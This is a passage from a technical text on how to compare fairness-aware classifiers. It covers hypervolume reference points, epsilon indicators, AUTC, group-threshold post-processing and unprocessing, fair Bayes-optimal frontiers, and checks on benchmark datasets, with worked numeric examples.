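| B | 0.010 to 0.070 | 0.185 | 0.060 × 0.015 | 0.00090 |
| B | 0.070 to 0.100 | 0.158 | 0.030 × 0.042 | 0.00126 |
| B | 0.100 to 0.180 | 0.155 | 0.080 × 0.045 | 0.00360 |

A's total is 0.00628 and B's is 0.00576, so A wins. Moving only the error reference reverses the result:

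| Error reference | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.00628 | 0.00576 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.01428 | 0.01426 | A, barely |
| 0.50 | 0.05428 | 0.05676 | B |

The ranking reverses because B's area includes stricter budgets than A's. A's area starts at a violation of 0.020 and is 0.160 wide, while B's starts at 0.010 and is 0.170 wide. Raising the error reference by 0.30 therefore adds 0.30 × 0.160 = 0.048 to A's area and 0.30 × 0.170 = 0.051 to B's. The ranking flips at an error reference of 0.252.

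Dividing the hypervolume by the width of the whole range, 0.180, gives the average difference between the reference error and the method's error over all budgets from 0 to 0.180. A budget that the method cannot meet adds nothing, as if the method's error there equalled the reference error. The reference error is therefore the penalty for having no model that is fair enough. A reference error of 0.20 makes the penalty mild, while 0.50 makes it as bad as guessing at random.

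Some studies use a very distant reference point. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of weighting training examples and placed the reference at (1, 1), the worst possible value on both axes. Many of the resulting hypervolumes were close to 1, which leaves little room to tell methods apart. In the income example, the same reference gives hypervolumes of 0.830 for A and 0.835 for B. The unmitigated baseline and the constant prediction together score 0.832, which is higher than A, even though neither uses a fairness method. Most of the area lies at errors and violations that nobody would accept.

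Sakata and Fukuchi instead set the reference point from the results. They rescale both axes so that the non-dominated models of all methods run from 0 to 1, then place the reference point 1/(N − 1) beyond the worst corner, where N is the largest number of non-dominated models from any method in one run. For A and B alone, N is 3 and the reference point lies at an error of about 0.20 and a violation of 0.175, so A scores higher. If the team adds a third method that always predicts "no", the range of errors extends to 0.250 and the reference point moves to an error of 0.299 and a violation of 0.180. B then scores higher, by 0.0226 to 0.0221, although the models of A and B have not changed.

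A better reference point is the constant prediction's error and the baseline's violation, because both are fixed before anyone compares methods. The team should also add the baseline and the constant prediction to every method's set, since any user could fall back on them. The hypervolumes of A and B then differ by only 0.00002, which is a tie on this data, and moving the error reference further out does not change that.

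### What a higher hypervolume implies

If one set of models is better than another in the sense of Zitzler and colleagues, it has the larger hypervolume for any reference point that is worse than all the models on both error and unfairness. Method C, for example, scores 0.00733 at an error reference of 0.20 and 0.05833 at 0.50, higher than A and B in both cases. The rule can fail when the reference point is too close. With an error reference of 0.18, B's fairest model adds no area, so removing it would make B worse without lowering its score.

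A higher hypervolume shows only that the other curve is not better. The curve with the higher hypervolume may dominate, or the two may cross, as A and B do. In the credit experiment of Feurer and colleagues, the random forest had the higher hypervolume after 200 configurations, but some of the linear models were not dominated by any forest, so neither type of model was better in general.

Zitzler and colleagues proved that no finite list of scores, each computed from one set alone, can identify exactly the pairs in which one set is better. Their proof starts from a falling line in the plane. No point on the line dominates another, so every subset of it is a possible trade-off curve. For any k, there are more of these subsets than lists of k numbers, so two different subsets must have the same scores. Any rule based on those scores gives the same result when either subset is compared with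 a third set, even where only one of the two is better than that set.

The theorem does not cover real curves, which have a limited number of points. Zitzler and colleagues show that one number could encode all the points in such a set by interleaving the digits of their coordinates, but it would be useless in practice because it does not show how much better one set is than another. They therefore also consider ordinary scores, and require that a method score at least as high as its rival on all of them exactly when it matches or beats that rival. This takes at least as many scores as there are axes, even if each set contains only one model, so comparing methods on error and violation takes at least two.

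Scores computed from both methods' models together can show whether one curve beats the other. The simplest is the share of one method's models that the other method matches or beats. This share is zero in both directions for A and B, but for C and B it is 100% in one direction and zero in the other.

The epsilon indicator measures how far a method falls short. In the additive form given by *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, it is

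I(A, B) = the smallest δ such that, for every model b of B, some model a of A has error(a) ≤ error(b) + δ and violation(a) ≤ violation(b) + δ

A is better than B exactly when I(A, B) is zero or less and I(B, A) is above zero. In the running example, both values are 0.010, so neither curve is better. A covers B's fairest model only with an allowance of 0.010, and B covers two of A's models only with the same allowance. I(C, A) is −0.001 and I(A, C) is 0.010, which confirms that C dominates A.

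The indicator has weaknesses as a measure of size. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) points out that it depends on a single model and a single axis. It is therefore less sensitive than hypervolume to differences elsewhere. It also treats 0.01 of error and 0.01 of violation as equally important. Zitzler and colleagues' original version avoids the problem of units by multiplying instead of adding. However, it needs positive values on both axes, and a fair classifier's violation can be zero.

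### Area under the trade-off curve

Xian and colleagues compared up to 24 combinations of language model, fairness method and input features on each dataset, too many to judge from plots. They introduced the area under the trade-off curve (AUTC), which they compute as follows.

1. Keep the non-dominated results.
2. Add the constant prediction at zero violation, and extend the curve to the right at the highest accuracy the method reached.
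3. Join the points with straight lines. T(u) is the accuracy of the resulting curve at violation u.
4. Measure the area above the constant prediction's accuracy b, up to a cutoff v, and divide it by the area that a perfect classifier would have:

   AUTC = ∫₀ᵛ (v − u)^γ max(0, T(u) − b) du / ∫₀ᵛ (v − u)^γ (1 − b) du

If γ is 0, this score is closely related to hypervolume with the recommended reference point, except that straight lines, not steps, connect the points. The score is therefore appropriate only if randomised classifiers are acceptable. Step 1 uses test results, so the curve is an optimistic front, although Xian and colleagues had already selected the models on validation data.

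The cutoff v and the exponent γ address a flaw in the plain area under the curve. Because the curve extends to the right, an accurate but unfair model keeps gaining area at high violations. On a dataset of online comments, one penalty method could have scored well through accuracy alone, despite a poor trade-off at low violations. Xian and colleagues set γ to 1, so the weight is highest for the strictest budgets and falls steadily to zero at v. They set v to the violation of the most accurate classifier built on a language model, which was 0.177 for demographic parity on Adult.

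For the income example, b is 0.75 and a natural choice for v is the baseline's violation, 0.180:

| | A | B | Baseline mixed with constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.347 | 0.348 | 0.200 |
| γ = 1 | 0.313 | 0.317 | 0.133 |

The last column shows the trivial trade-off line, which Xian and colleagues also use as their comparison without a fairness method. A and B are both far above it and close to each other. A has the lower error over more than three quarters of the range, but B is slightly ahead overall because its lead at the strictest budgets is much larger than A's lead anywhere.

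Any area is an average over the budgets that different decision-makers might have. Setting γ = 0 weights every budget between zero and v equally, while γ = 1 gives strict budgets more weight than loose ones. Averaging is reasonable for a benchmark whose future users are unknown, but a lender that already knows its limit has no reason to include other budgets.

### Error at a fixed budget

If the limit on unfairness is known, a simpler comparison is the lowest error each method achieves within that limit. The result is in units a decision-maker understands. For instance, at a limit of 0.12, method A makes three fewer mistakes per 1,000 people than method B.

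The weakness is that the winner can depend on the exact budget. At 0.069, A wins by 0.025, because B's second model exceeds the budget by 0.001 and B has to use its third. At 0.070, B's second model qualifies and B wins by 0.002. A test set with 1,000 men and 500 women is too small to distinguish violations that close, so the team should check whether the conclusion holds at neighbouring budgets. It should also name its budgets in advance, because otherwise either team in the running example could pick two of the four budgets above and report a win at both.

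### Standard and inverted hypervolume

All the scores so far use only a method's best models. Bad models from the same sweep do not change the hypervolume, even though a user might pick one. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore also report an inverted hypervolume, for which smaller values are better. It measures the area of the rectangles between the method's models and a reference point at the best corner, where error and violation are both low.

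Suppose A's sweep also contained a model at (0.190, 0.110). A's second model dominates it, so A's standard hypervolume stays at 0.00628. A's inverted hypervolume, with the best corner at an error of 0.150 and zero violation, rises from 0.00102 to 0.00442, compared with 0.00098 for B.

Sakata and Fukuchi used the pair to compare GFB, their threshold-adjusting method, with several others, including FairBiNN. FairBiNN trains some layers of a network for accuracy and others for fairness, and needs a new model for each setting. The table gives averages over five runs.

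| Dataset | Standard, GFB | Standard, FairBiNN | Inverted, GFB | Inverted, FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.820 | 0.692 | 0.227 | 0.383 |
| UTKFace (predicting age from photographs) | 0.858 | 0.888 | 0.101 | 0.258 |
| Adult | 0.801 | 0.755 | 0.251 | 0.351 |
| COMPAS | 0.816 | 0.841 | 0.140 | 0.216 |

On UTKFace and COMPAS, FairBiNN has a higher standard score than GFB but a worse inverted score. Sakata and Fukuchi conclude that FairBiNN finds some very good models and some poor ones, while GFB is more consistent. The difference in standard score held across most runs on UTKFace. On COMPAS it was about 0.025, which is smaller than the standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.07.

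GFB had an advantage on the standard score because its developers chose its final model by validation hypervolume, while two of the competing methods used a validation loss. The developers also tested whether moving the reference point changed the rankings and found few changes, but they never moved it more than half the observed range beyond the worst corner. The test could therefore have missed reversals like the one in the example with A and B, which occurred at a more distant point.

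The inverted score is also flawed because adding a model, even a good one, can only worsen it or leave it unchanged. If B dropped its fairest model, its inverted hypervolume would improve from 0.00098 to 0.00071, although B would be less useful. A method that reaches lower violations can therefore look worse on this score just because it covers more of the range. A clearer way to find unreliable settings is to count how many of the method's models are dominated by another of its own models on test data, and to measure by how much.

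### When one method reaches violations the other never does

Unequal coverage probably explains part of FairBiNN's higher standard scores. Its curves on UTKFace and COMPAS extend to lower violations than GFB's. At violation levels where both methods have models, GFB is often at least as accurate, most visibly on UTKFace. The hypervolume combines these two differences into one number, so a reader who can accept a moderate violation would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

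Reporting the shared range and the extra coverage separately is clearer. A and B both have models for budgets from 0.020 to 0.180. Over that range, A's error is lower by 0.0042 on average, whatever the error reference. Between 0.010 and 0.020, only B has a fair model, and its error is 0.065 lower than that of the constant prediction. Multiplied by the widths of the two ranges, these advantages are 0.00067 for A and 0.00065 for B. They almost cancel, so the hypervolume with the recommended reference was a tie.

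A team should try stronger settings before it treats missing coverage as a failure of the method. A's sweep ended at a penalty weight of 5, and a weight of 10 might have reached a violation of 0.010. If violations stop falling as the weight rises, the missing coverage is a limit of the method. The team should also check that the extra coverage beats the trivial trade-off line. At a violation of 0.010, that line has an error of 0.244 and B's model has an error of 0.185, so B's extra coverage is useful.

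### A decision procedure

The range over which each method is superior should come before any score.

1. Before training, write down the budgets or the range that matter, and whether randomised classifiers are acceptable.
2. Add the same unmitigated baseline and constant prediction to both methods' sets.
3. Test for full dominance. A cautious claim requires the winner's pessimistic front to dominate the loser's optimistic front, as Feurer and colleagues propose.
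4. If neither method dominates, list the ranges of budgets on which each has the lower error, with the size of the lead and its uncertainty.
5. State the lowest violation each method reaches, after trying stronger settings.
6. Give both errors at the budgets chosen in step 1.
7. Only then add a summary score. Use the constant prediction's error and the baseline's violation as the reference point, and show whether the ranking changes at a more distant one. If the score and the ranges point to different winners, base the conclusion on the ranges.

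For A and B, suppose the difference in error has a standard error of about 0.003, as in the earlier paired comparison on 5,000 people. Neither method would then dominate. For budgets between 0.010 and 0.020, B is the only choice. From 0.020 to 0.070, A has the lower error, by 0.010 over most of the range, but its lead is at most 0.0055 if the user accepts randomised classifiers. Above 0.070, the lead switches between the methods and is never more than 0.005, so the data are not enough to tell which method is better.

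## Testing against group thresholds and the best achievable curve

Even the best in-processing method can perform worse than the simpler approach of training the most accurate model available and then giving each group its own decision threshold. The thresholds take seconds to compute, so a method that needs many training runs should at least match their results. Comparing the method's curve with an estimate of the best achievable curve then shows how much room for improvement remains.

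### Group thresholds at any tolerance

Lowering a group's threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. The pairs of rates at all thresholds form the group's ROC curve, which runs from (0, 0), where the model selects nobody, to (1, 1), where it selects everybody. A team can also reach any point on the straight line between two points on the curve by choosing at random between their thresholds. These points fill the curve's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the curve.

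Exact equalized odds requires every group to be at the same point. The original post-processing method (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) finds the most accurate point inside every group's hull. In-processing methods usually leave a small violation, so comparing them with this exact solution puts post-processing at a disadvantage. This and the use of unequal base models are the two common errors that Cruz and Hardt found in earlier comparisons.

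Their remedy is relaxed post-processing, which lets the groups' rates differ by up to a tolerance r. It is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to minimise and the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. If group s has Pₛ truly positive and Nₛ truly negative people, the program is

minimise Σₛ [ Nₛ FPRₛ + Pₛ (1 − TPRₛ) ]

subject to (FPRₛ, TPRₛ) lying inside the hull of group s and, for every pair of groups a and b,

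|FPRₐ − FPR_b| ≤ r and |TPRₐ − TPR_b| ≤ r

The first line counts the mistakes, and a team can weight false positives and false negatives differently. For demographic parity, replace the last line with a limit on the gap in selection rates between groups. One trained model gives a whole trade-off curve, because only r changes between points.

The classifier from the section on fairness measures, which was tested on 1,500 people, shows how this works. Group A has 500 positives and 500 negatives, and group B has 150 positives and 350 negatives. Suppose the team has only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions, so each group's ROC curve has a single corner between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

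| Tolerance r | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or more | (0.200, 0.800) | (0.100, 0.600) | 19.7% |
| 0.10 | (0.175, 0.700) | (0.100, 0.600) | 22.2% |
| 0.05 | (0.164, 0.656) | (0.114, 0.606) | 23.5% |
| 0 | (0.156, 0.625) | (0.156, 0.625) | 25.1% |

At a tolerance of 0.10, the program keeps a random 87.5% of group A's positive predictions and doesn't change group B's predictions. At a tolerance of zero, it keeps 78% of group A's positive predictions and also selects 6% of the people in group B whom the model had rejected. A score with many values gives each hull more corners, so the program can mostly use ordinary thresholds. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot, exact equality requires some random decisions, but a tolerance of 0.05 requires none.

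The table also shows how comparing methods at different tolerances can be misleading. An in-processing method with an error of 24% at a violation of 0.05 would look better than exact post-processing, which has an error of 25.1%. But at the same tolerance of 0.05, group thresholds have an error of only 23.5%.

### Unprocessing

Unprocessing removes differences between base models by solving the same program on the fair model's scores with no limit on r. The result is the most accurate classifier that group thresholds can produce from those scores, so it serves as the fair method's unconstrained model.

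The reweighting example from the section on in-processing methods shows why this works. In group 1, the reduction gave truly positive people a weight of 0.9 and truly negative people a weight of 1.1. In group 2, these weights were 1.2 and 0.8. Someone whose true probability is 0.5 then has a score of 0.45 in group 1 and 0.60 in group 2. With thresholds of 0.45 and 0.60, the model makes the same decisions as one trained without the weights.

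A model trained only for accuracy barely changes under unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt prove that if a model's scores are calibrated within each group, the most accurate threshold is the same for every group. That threshold depends only on how heavily false positives and false negatives are weighted, and it is 0.5 when they are weighted equally.

Unprocessing does not exactly undo the effect of the fairness term, because thresholds cannot change the order of people within a group. If the term has changed that order, the unprocessed model may remain less accurate than one trained without it. Cruz and Hardt applied unprocessing to models from the exponentiated-gradient reduction and FairGBM on the census income data, and the results formed clusters that overlapped with those of ordinary models. These two methods had therefore lost little of the information in the scores.

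Suppose an ordinary model has an error of 0.180 and a violation of 0.250, and a fair model has an error of 0.200 and a violation of 0.050. Neither dominates the other. After unprocessing, the fair model has an error of 0.188, so its scores are somewhat worse than the ordinary model's. The team then uses group thresholds to post-process both sets of scores to a violation of 0.050, and gets errors of 0.195 for the ordinary model and 0.199 for the fair one. The ordinary model with thresholds therefore has the lowest error at that violation. The fair model's scores also do slightly better with thresholds than as originally trained, so the in-processing method had no advantage over thresholds in this example.

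### The experiment of Cruz and Hardt

The study covers 20 algorithms. Four are ordinary learners (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression). Each of these is also combined with each of two pre-processing methods and with the exponentiated-gradient reduction, and all except neural networks are combined with grid search. The last algorithm is FairGBM, which has its own boosted trees. One pre-processing method learns a new representation of the data that hides group membership. The other, the correlation remover, removes correlations between the features and the sensitive attribute.

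For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, using 50 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm. They then used the following procedure, which also works for testing a new method.

1. Split the data into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.
2. Unprocess every model on the validation data.
3. Choose the single model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness.
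4. Solve the linear program for this model on the validation data, at tolerances 0.01 apart, from zero up to the model's own violation.
5. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

The main experiment used five tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey and measured equalized odds across the four largest racial groups in the data. The violation was the largest difference between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate.

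| Prediction task | Records | Source of the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Boosted trees, no fairness method |
| Public health coverage | 1.1 million | Boosted trees, no fairness method |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Boosted trees with the correlation remover |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Boosted trees with grid search |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Boosted trees with the correlation remover |

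They repeated all five tasks with only the two largest groups, White and Black. They also used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, with three racial and ethnic groups, to predict whether people used medical services at least ten times a year. This makes 11 scenarios and about 11,000 models. They left out COMPAS because of measurement bias and leaked labels. They also left out the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records from the 1970s and coding errors that make it impossible to recover a person's sex.

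In all 11 scenarios, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of violation, within 95% bootstrap intervals. The reduction and FairGBM had the best curves among the fairness methods on their own. The two pre-processing methods did poorly, and the learned representations reached low violations only with a large loss of accuracy.

On three of the five census tasks, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. This is weak evidence that fairness methods improve accuracy, as the section on baselines explained, but it limits the conclusion. The experiment shows that group thresholds are enough once a team has the best available scores, and on the change-of-address task those scores came from an in-processing method.

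The comparison was demanding in one respect, because it set a single model against 1,000 others, some of which must have been lucky on the test data. However, a model slightly better than the threshold curve would still count as a match if it fell inside the interval. On the census tasks, any advantage hidden this way would be small, since even the smallest test set in the main experiment had over 100,000 people. The medical survey had only 15,675, and its intervals were wide. Two of the 11 scenarios, employment and change of address with only two groups, are also nearly uninformative, because the most accurate models already had violations below 0.01 and there was almost nothing to correct.

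When an in-processing method only ties with group thresholds, the thresholds still have the advantage in computing time. The reduction and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary boosted trees, though FairGBM took only a little longer. Solving the linear program for the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

### When group thresholds can lose

Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2017 that post-processing is suboptimal for some loss functions and predictors. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge these counterexamples. A small calculation shows how this can happen.

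Suppose half of all applicants repay. Group membership alone predicts repayment correctly for 90% of them and an income test for 89%, and the two predictions are independent among people with the same outcome. When they disagree, group membership is more often right, so the most accurate rule approves all of one group and none of the other, with an error of 10%. If the team keeps only these decisions, it can satisfy equalized odds only with an error of 50%, because everyone in a group has the same prediction. An in-processing method could instead use the income test, which has an error of 11% and equal error rates in both groups.

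The failure disappears if the team keeps the probabilities. In the favoured group, these are 0.99 for people who pass the income test and 0.53 for those who fail, compared with 0.47 and 0.01 in the other group. Thresholds of 0.75 for the favoured group and 0.25 for the other approve exactly the people who pass, so post-processing also reaches 11%. This fits the theorem by Hardt and colleagues, which Cruz and Hardt rely on, that post-processing is close to optimal when the scores are close to the true probabilities in squared error.

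None of the 11,000 models provided a real counterexample, so the evidence supports Cruz and Hardt for well-trained boosted trees on large tabular datasets. They note that scores may be further from the true probabilities on smaller datasets, and they call for research on when post-processing fails in practice.

US lenders generally cannot apply group thresholds because they are not allowed to use the sensitive attribute at prediction time. The experiment does not test which method would perform best under this restriction.

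The best rule without the attribute can treat two applicants with the same chance of repaying differently, as in the reduction example, so a single threshold on the repayment score is not a substitute for group thresholds. For a lender in this position, group thresholds show what would be possible with the attribute, but the lender should choose between methods that do not use it. This objection is sound, and more experiments on models that use the attribute would not resolve it.

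**Images and text.** Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data. Sakata and Fukuchi compared a threshold method, FairBayes, with in-processing methods on Adult, COMPAS and two image datasets, using demographic parity as the fairness criterion. EPO is a multi-objective method that trains one model for each chosen balance between the two losses. Earlier sections describe FairBiNN and YOTO. The table gives the average hypervolume over five runs, and higher is better.

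| Dataset | FairBayes (thresholds) | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (images) | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.607 |
| UTKFace (images) | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.748 |
| Adult (tabular) | 0.785 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.649 |
| COMPAS (tabular) | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.644 |

Group thresholds beat YOTO on every dataset and beat all three in-processing methods on Adult. EPO had higher averages than thresholds on the other three datasets, as did FairBiNN on COMPAS, but these leads were no larger than about one standard deviation between runs. Only FairBiNN's lead on UTKFace, 0.068 with standard deviations of 0.02, is clearly more than noise, and part of it may reflect FairBiNN's coverage of lower violations.

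The paper's own method, GFB, is a hybrid that uses the same threshold search as FairBayes but trains the network to suit it. As the tolerance loosens, a group's threshold moves from the value required for perfect parity back towards 0.5. Each person whose score it passes gets the more likely prediction again, which raises the expected number of correct predictions by |2η − 1|, where η is the person's probability of a positive label. If the threshold starts at 0.70, someone at 0.69 adds 0.38 and someone at 0.55 adds only 0.10. GFB therefore adds a loss term that pulls scores lying between the parity threshold and 0.5 closer to the parity threshold, so that a small loosening recovers most of the accuracy.

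GFB's average lead over FairBayes was 0.094 on CelebA and 0.038 on UTKFace, but only 0.016 on Adult. On COMPAS the average was 0.057, but the median was only 0.002. Training for fairness therefore improved thresholding most consistently on the image datasets, which Cruz and Hardt made no claims about.

This result does not show that in-processing beats thresholds on images. Sakata and Fukuchi did not unprocess their models, so GFB may have done better only because it learned more accurate scores. In that case, the advice to apply thresholds to the best scores would still hold. FairBayes is also a weaker baseline than the linear program. It links the two thresholds by a formula that is optimal only for calibrated probabilities, which the focal loss used for training does not generally produce. The linear program searches the ROC curves directly and does not need calibration.

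Someone whose fairness target may change will wait much longer with some methods than with others. On CelebA, FairBayes and GFB adjusted to a new tolerance in about 0.05 seconds, while FairBiNN needed another 37 minutes of training and EPO needed another 76.

Chai and colleagues tested another hybrid, which retrains a network's last layer together with a separate offset for each group. Changing only the offsets would be the same as setting group thresholds, so thresholding is a special case of their method. The table compares it with a published threshold method, averaged over three runs. The violation is the sum of the two equalized odds gaps, in percentage points.

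| Dataset | Thresholds: accuracy | Thresholds: violation | Retrained layer: accuracy | Retrained layer: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.1% | 3.0 | 83.5% | 3.1 |
| COMPAS | 63.6% | 2.2 | 63.9% | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 80.8% | 5.5 | 81.5% | 3.0 |

The retrained layer did better on COMPAS and CelebA, and on Adult it was more accurate at nearly the same violation. But the threshold method's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on both Adult and CelebA, so three runs are too few to settle the accuracy differences. Both methods also need the sensitive attribute for every prediction. The objection about images is therefore plausible but unproven, and a proper test would combine unprocessing with the relaxed linear program.

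### The fair Bayes-optimal classifier

A threshold curve on test data shows what a team can achieve, but a better model might achieve more. To find the limit, suppose that the team knows every person's true probability η of a positive label, given their features and group. Predicting 1 instead of 0 for this person changes the expected accuracy in proportion to 2η − 1. It also changes the violation, in proportion to some weight w. The most accurate rule at a given violation selects a person when

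2η − 1 > t × w

where t is the price of a unit of violation. The team raises t from zero until the rule meets its tolerance, which takes a simple one-dimensional search.

For demographic parity, w is 1/p₁ in the group with the higher selection rate and −1/p₀ in the other, where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares. The thresholds are therefore

η > 1/2 + t/(2p₁) and η > 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

With group shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and a fairness penalty of 1/15, the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.40, the same pair that the reduction produced by changing the weights on mistakes.

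For equal opportunity, only truly positive people count towards the violation, so w also depends on η. If q₁ and q₀ are the shares of the whole population that are truly positive members of each group, the thresholds are

η > q₁/(2q₁ − t) and η > q₀/(2q₀ + t)

In the example with 1,500 people, q₁ is 1/3 and q₀ is 0.1, so a price of 0.05 gives thresholds of 0.54 and 0.40.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that rules of this form are optimal, using the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical test at a given rate of false alarms. (One of their formulas for demographic parity omits the 2 in front of the group's share, but their general theorem includes it.) They also prove that the frontier is convex for any violation that is a weighted sum of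 the decisions, so each further reduction of the same size in the violation lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

The simplest version of the theorem assumes that no two people have exactly the same probability. The invented bank breaks this assumption, so its optimal rule for a violation of 0.15 must refuse half of the middle-band men at random.

A team that knew the true probabilities and the group labels, and was allowed to randomise, could reach every point on this frontier. In practice it has to estimate the probabilities, and Wilms and Heitz describe two ways to estimate the frontier. The first is to train a model, try many pairs of thresholds on test data and keep the pairs that no other pair dominates. The second is to estimate only how the probabilities are distributed within each group, then calculate the error and violation of each pair of thresholds from these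 distributions. They argue that the second is easier because it does not require an accurate prediction for each person.

Both estimates depend on how well the features separate people. Suppose half of a population has a true probability of 0.9 of a positive label and the other half 0.3. The lowest possible error is the average of 0.1 and 0.3, or 20%. A model that cannot tell the two halves apart would give everyone 0.6. That score is perfectly calibrated, but it implies a lowest possible error of 40%. A fair method with a better model could easily reach 30% and appear to cross the frontier, because the estimated frontier was wrong. Overconfident scores cause the opposite mistake, implying an error too low for any classifier to reach.

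A team should choose the pairs of thresholds on validation data, as it would for any other set of models. The curve then shows achieved results rather than an upper bound. Another model can cross it because its scores are better or because of sampling error, which the confidence intervals of Taufiq and colleagues address.

A frontier can also understate what is achievable because it is computed from too narrow a class of rules. For demographic parity, the best rule always selects people above a threshold. But Wilms and Heitz show that for some measures of how decisions benefit or harm people, the best rule for a group may select people below a threshold, which means preferring those less likely to succeed. A curve built only from ordinary thresholds then falls short of the true frontier, and a method that can use other rules could cross that curve. Few organisations would want to deploy such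 a rule, so a crossing of this kind is a reason to reconsider the fairness measure.

### Computing the frontier without training fair models

Kozdoba and colleagues calculate the frontier for demographic parity directly. They consider fair representations, which are transformed versions of the data that conceal group membership from any later classifier. Their measure of unfairness is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares at each value of the representation. For the invented bank, men are split 50%, 30% and 20% across the bands and women 20%, 30% and 50%, so the distance is

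(0.30 + 0 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.30

Any rule that uses only the band therefore has a gap in approval rates of at most 0.30, and the accuracy-only rule reaches this maximum.

The calculation divides the label probabilities into bins instead of working with all the features, because people in the same group with the same label probability are interchangeable. The team also proves that each value of an optimal representation needs to come from at most one type of person in each group. Finding the best representation then means deciding how much of each bin in one group to merge with each bin in the other. This is a small optimisation problem, which the team solves once for every violation limit. The calculation needs only an ordinary model that estimates the probabilities.

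The same frontier applies to single classifiers when performance is measured by classification error. A classifier's yes-or-no decision is itself a representation with two values, and its total variation distance is the gap in selection rates. Conversely, a classifier built on any representation has a gap no larger than that representation's distance. The lowest error at every limit is therefore the same for classifiers and representations. When Kozdoba and colleagues tested two widely used fair classification methods, both did clearly worse than the computed frontier.

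The method assumes a binary sensitive attribute and accurate probabilities. If these assumptions hold, a team that is allowed to use the attribute and randomise its decisions can reach the frontier. A real curve can still appear to cross the frontier for the same reasons as before, since weak probability estimates make the frontier too pessimistic. This method also adds two causes of its own. Wide bins discard information by treating people with different probabilities as identical, and the solver may return a suboptimal solution because the optimisation problem is not convex except at zero violation, where it becomes a linear program.

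### A ceiling from confusion rates

The frontier of Chai and colleagues needs neither individual probabilities nor a particular fairness method. Its unknowns are the true positive and true negative rates of the two groups:

z = (TPR₀, TNR₀, TPR₁, TNR₁)

Accuracy is a weighted sum of these four rates, and each equalized odds gap is a difference between two of them. For each limit on the violation, a convex program finds the rates that give the highest accuracy, subject to the caps on overall and group accuracy described in the section on baselines. Chai and colleagues also use these rates to study the trade-off between fairness notions.

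The approach assumes that these caps are right. Even then, the result is only an upper bound on accuracy, because the program does not check whether any classifier has the rates it finds.

The example with 1,500 people shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose the caps are the classifier's accuracies, 80% in group A and 81% in group B. A true positive rate of 0.775 and a false positive rate of 0.175 in both groups would match both caps exactly with zero violation, so the ceiling corresponds to an error of 19.7% at every tolerance. But at a false positive rate of 0.175, the existing decisions allow a true positive rate of at most 0.70 in group A and 0.63 in group B, and their lowest error at zero violation is 25.1%.

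Chai and colleagues designed their ceiling partly because the curves of real methods crossed earlier frontiers. One of these frontiers, FACT, starts from a trained classifier's decisions and flips some of them at random, as in the table of tolerances above. It doesn't use the other thresholds the score allows. The paper proves that if the groups' ROC curves are concave, adding those thresholds always gives higher accuracy at the same violation. FACT also has a problem with finite data, because flipping decisions reaches different rates on the training set than on the test set. In Chai and colleagues' plots, several methods crossed the FACT frontier, and some crossed a version with the extra thresholds.

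A real curve can also cross the new ceiling if the caps are too low. On Adult, the ordinary network averaged 85.16% accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.30 points, so a single fair model with 85.4% accuracy could be above the ceiling by chance. If the excess is larger, the team should check the baseline as described earlier and recalculate the caps.

A team can plot this ceiling with the test results of group thresholds. The frontier should lie between the two if the caps are right and sampling error is small. In the example, this puts it between 19.7% and 25.1% error at zero violation. An in-processing method with 22% error would beat thresholds on the existing decisions, and the team could then unprocess it to find out whether better scores explain the gain. The team would still not know how far 22% is from the best possible result, because the ceiling may be unreachable.

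## Comparing methods across datasets and fairness notions

Each comparison so far holds for one dataset and one fairness notion. Researchers who introduce a method usually test it on several datasets and combine the results to reach a broader conclusion. Which method performs best can depend on which datasets they choose and how they combine the results.

### Choosing the datasets

A dataset is useful for comparing fairness methods only if the unmitigated baseline's fairness violation is clearly larger than its variation between runs. Han and colleagues checked this for the Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB, ICLR 2024). They trained the baseline ten times on each dataset, with new data splits and seeds. The table gives some of the average violations by gender, in percentage points, with standard deviations.

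| Dataset | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 14.2 ± 3.1 |
| ACS income | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 3.4 ± 0.6 |
| KDDCensus | 3.6 ± 1.6 | 15.0 ± 7.1 |
| German credit | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 14.5 ± 11.6 |
| ACS mobility | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 |

The ACS mobility data shows almost no disparity for a fairness method to correct. The German credit data does show one, but with only 1,000 records, the disparity varies so much between runs that a method could appear to halve it by chance. Han and colleagues advise against using datasets where the bias is too small, and separately flag those where it is present but unstable.

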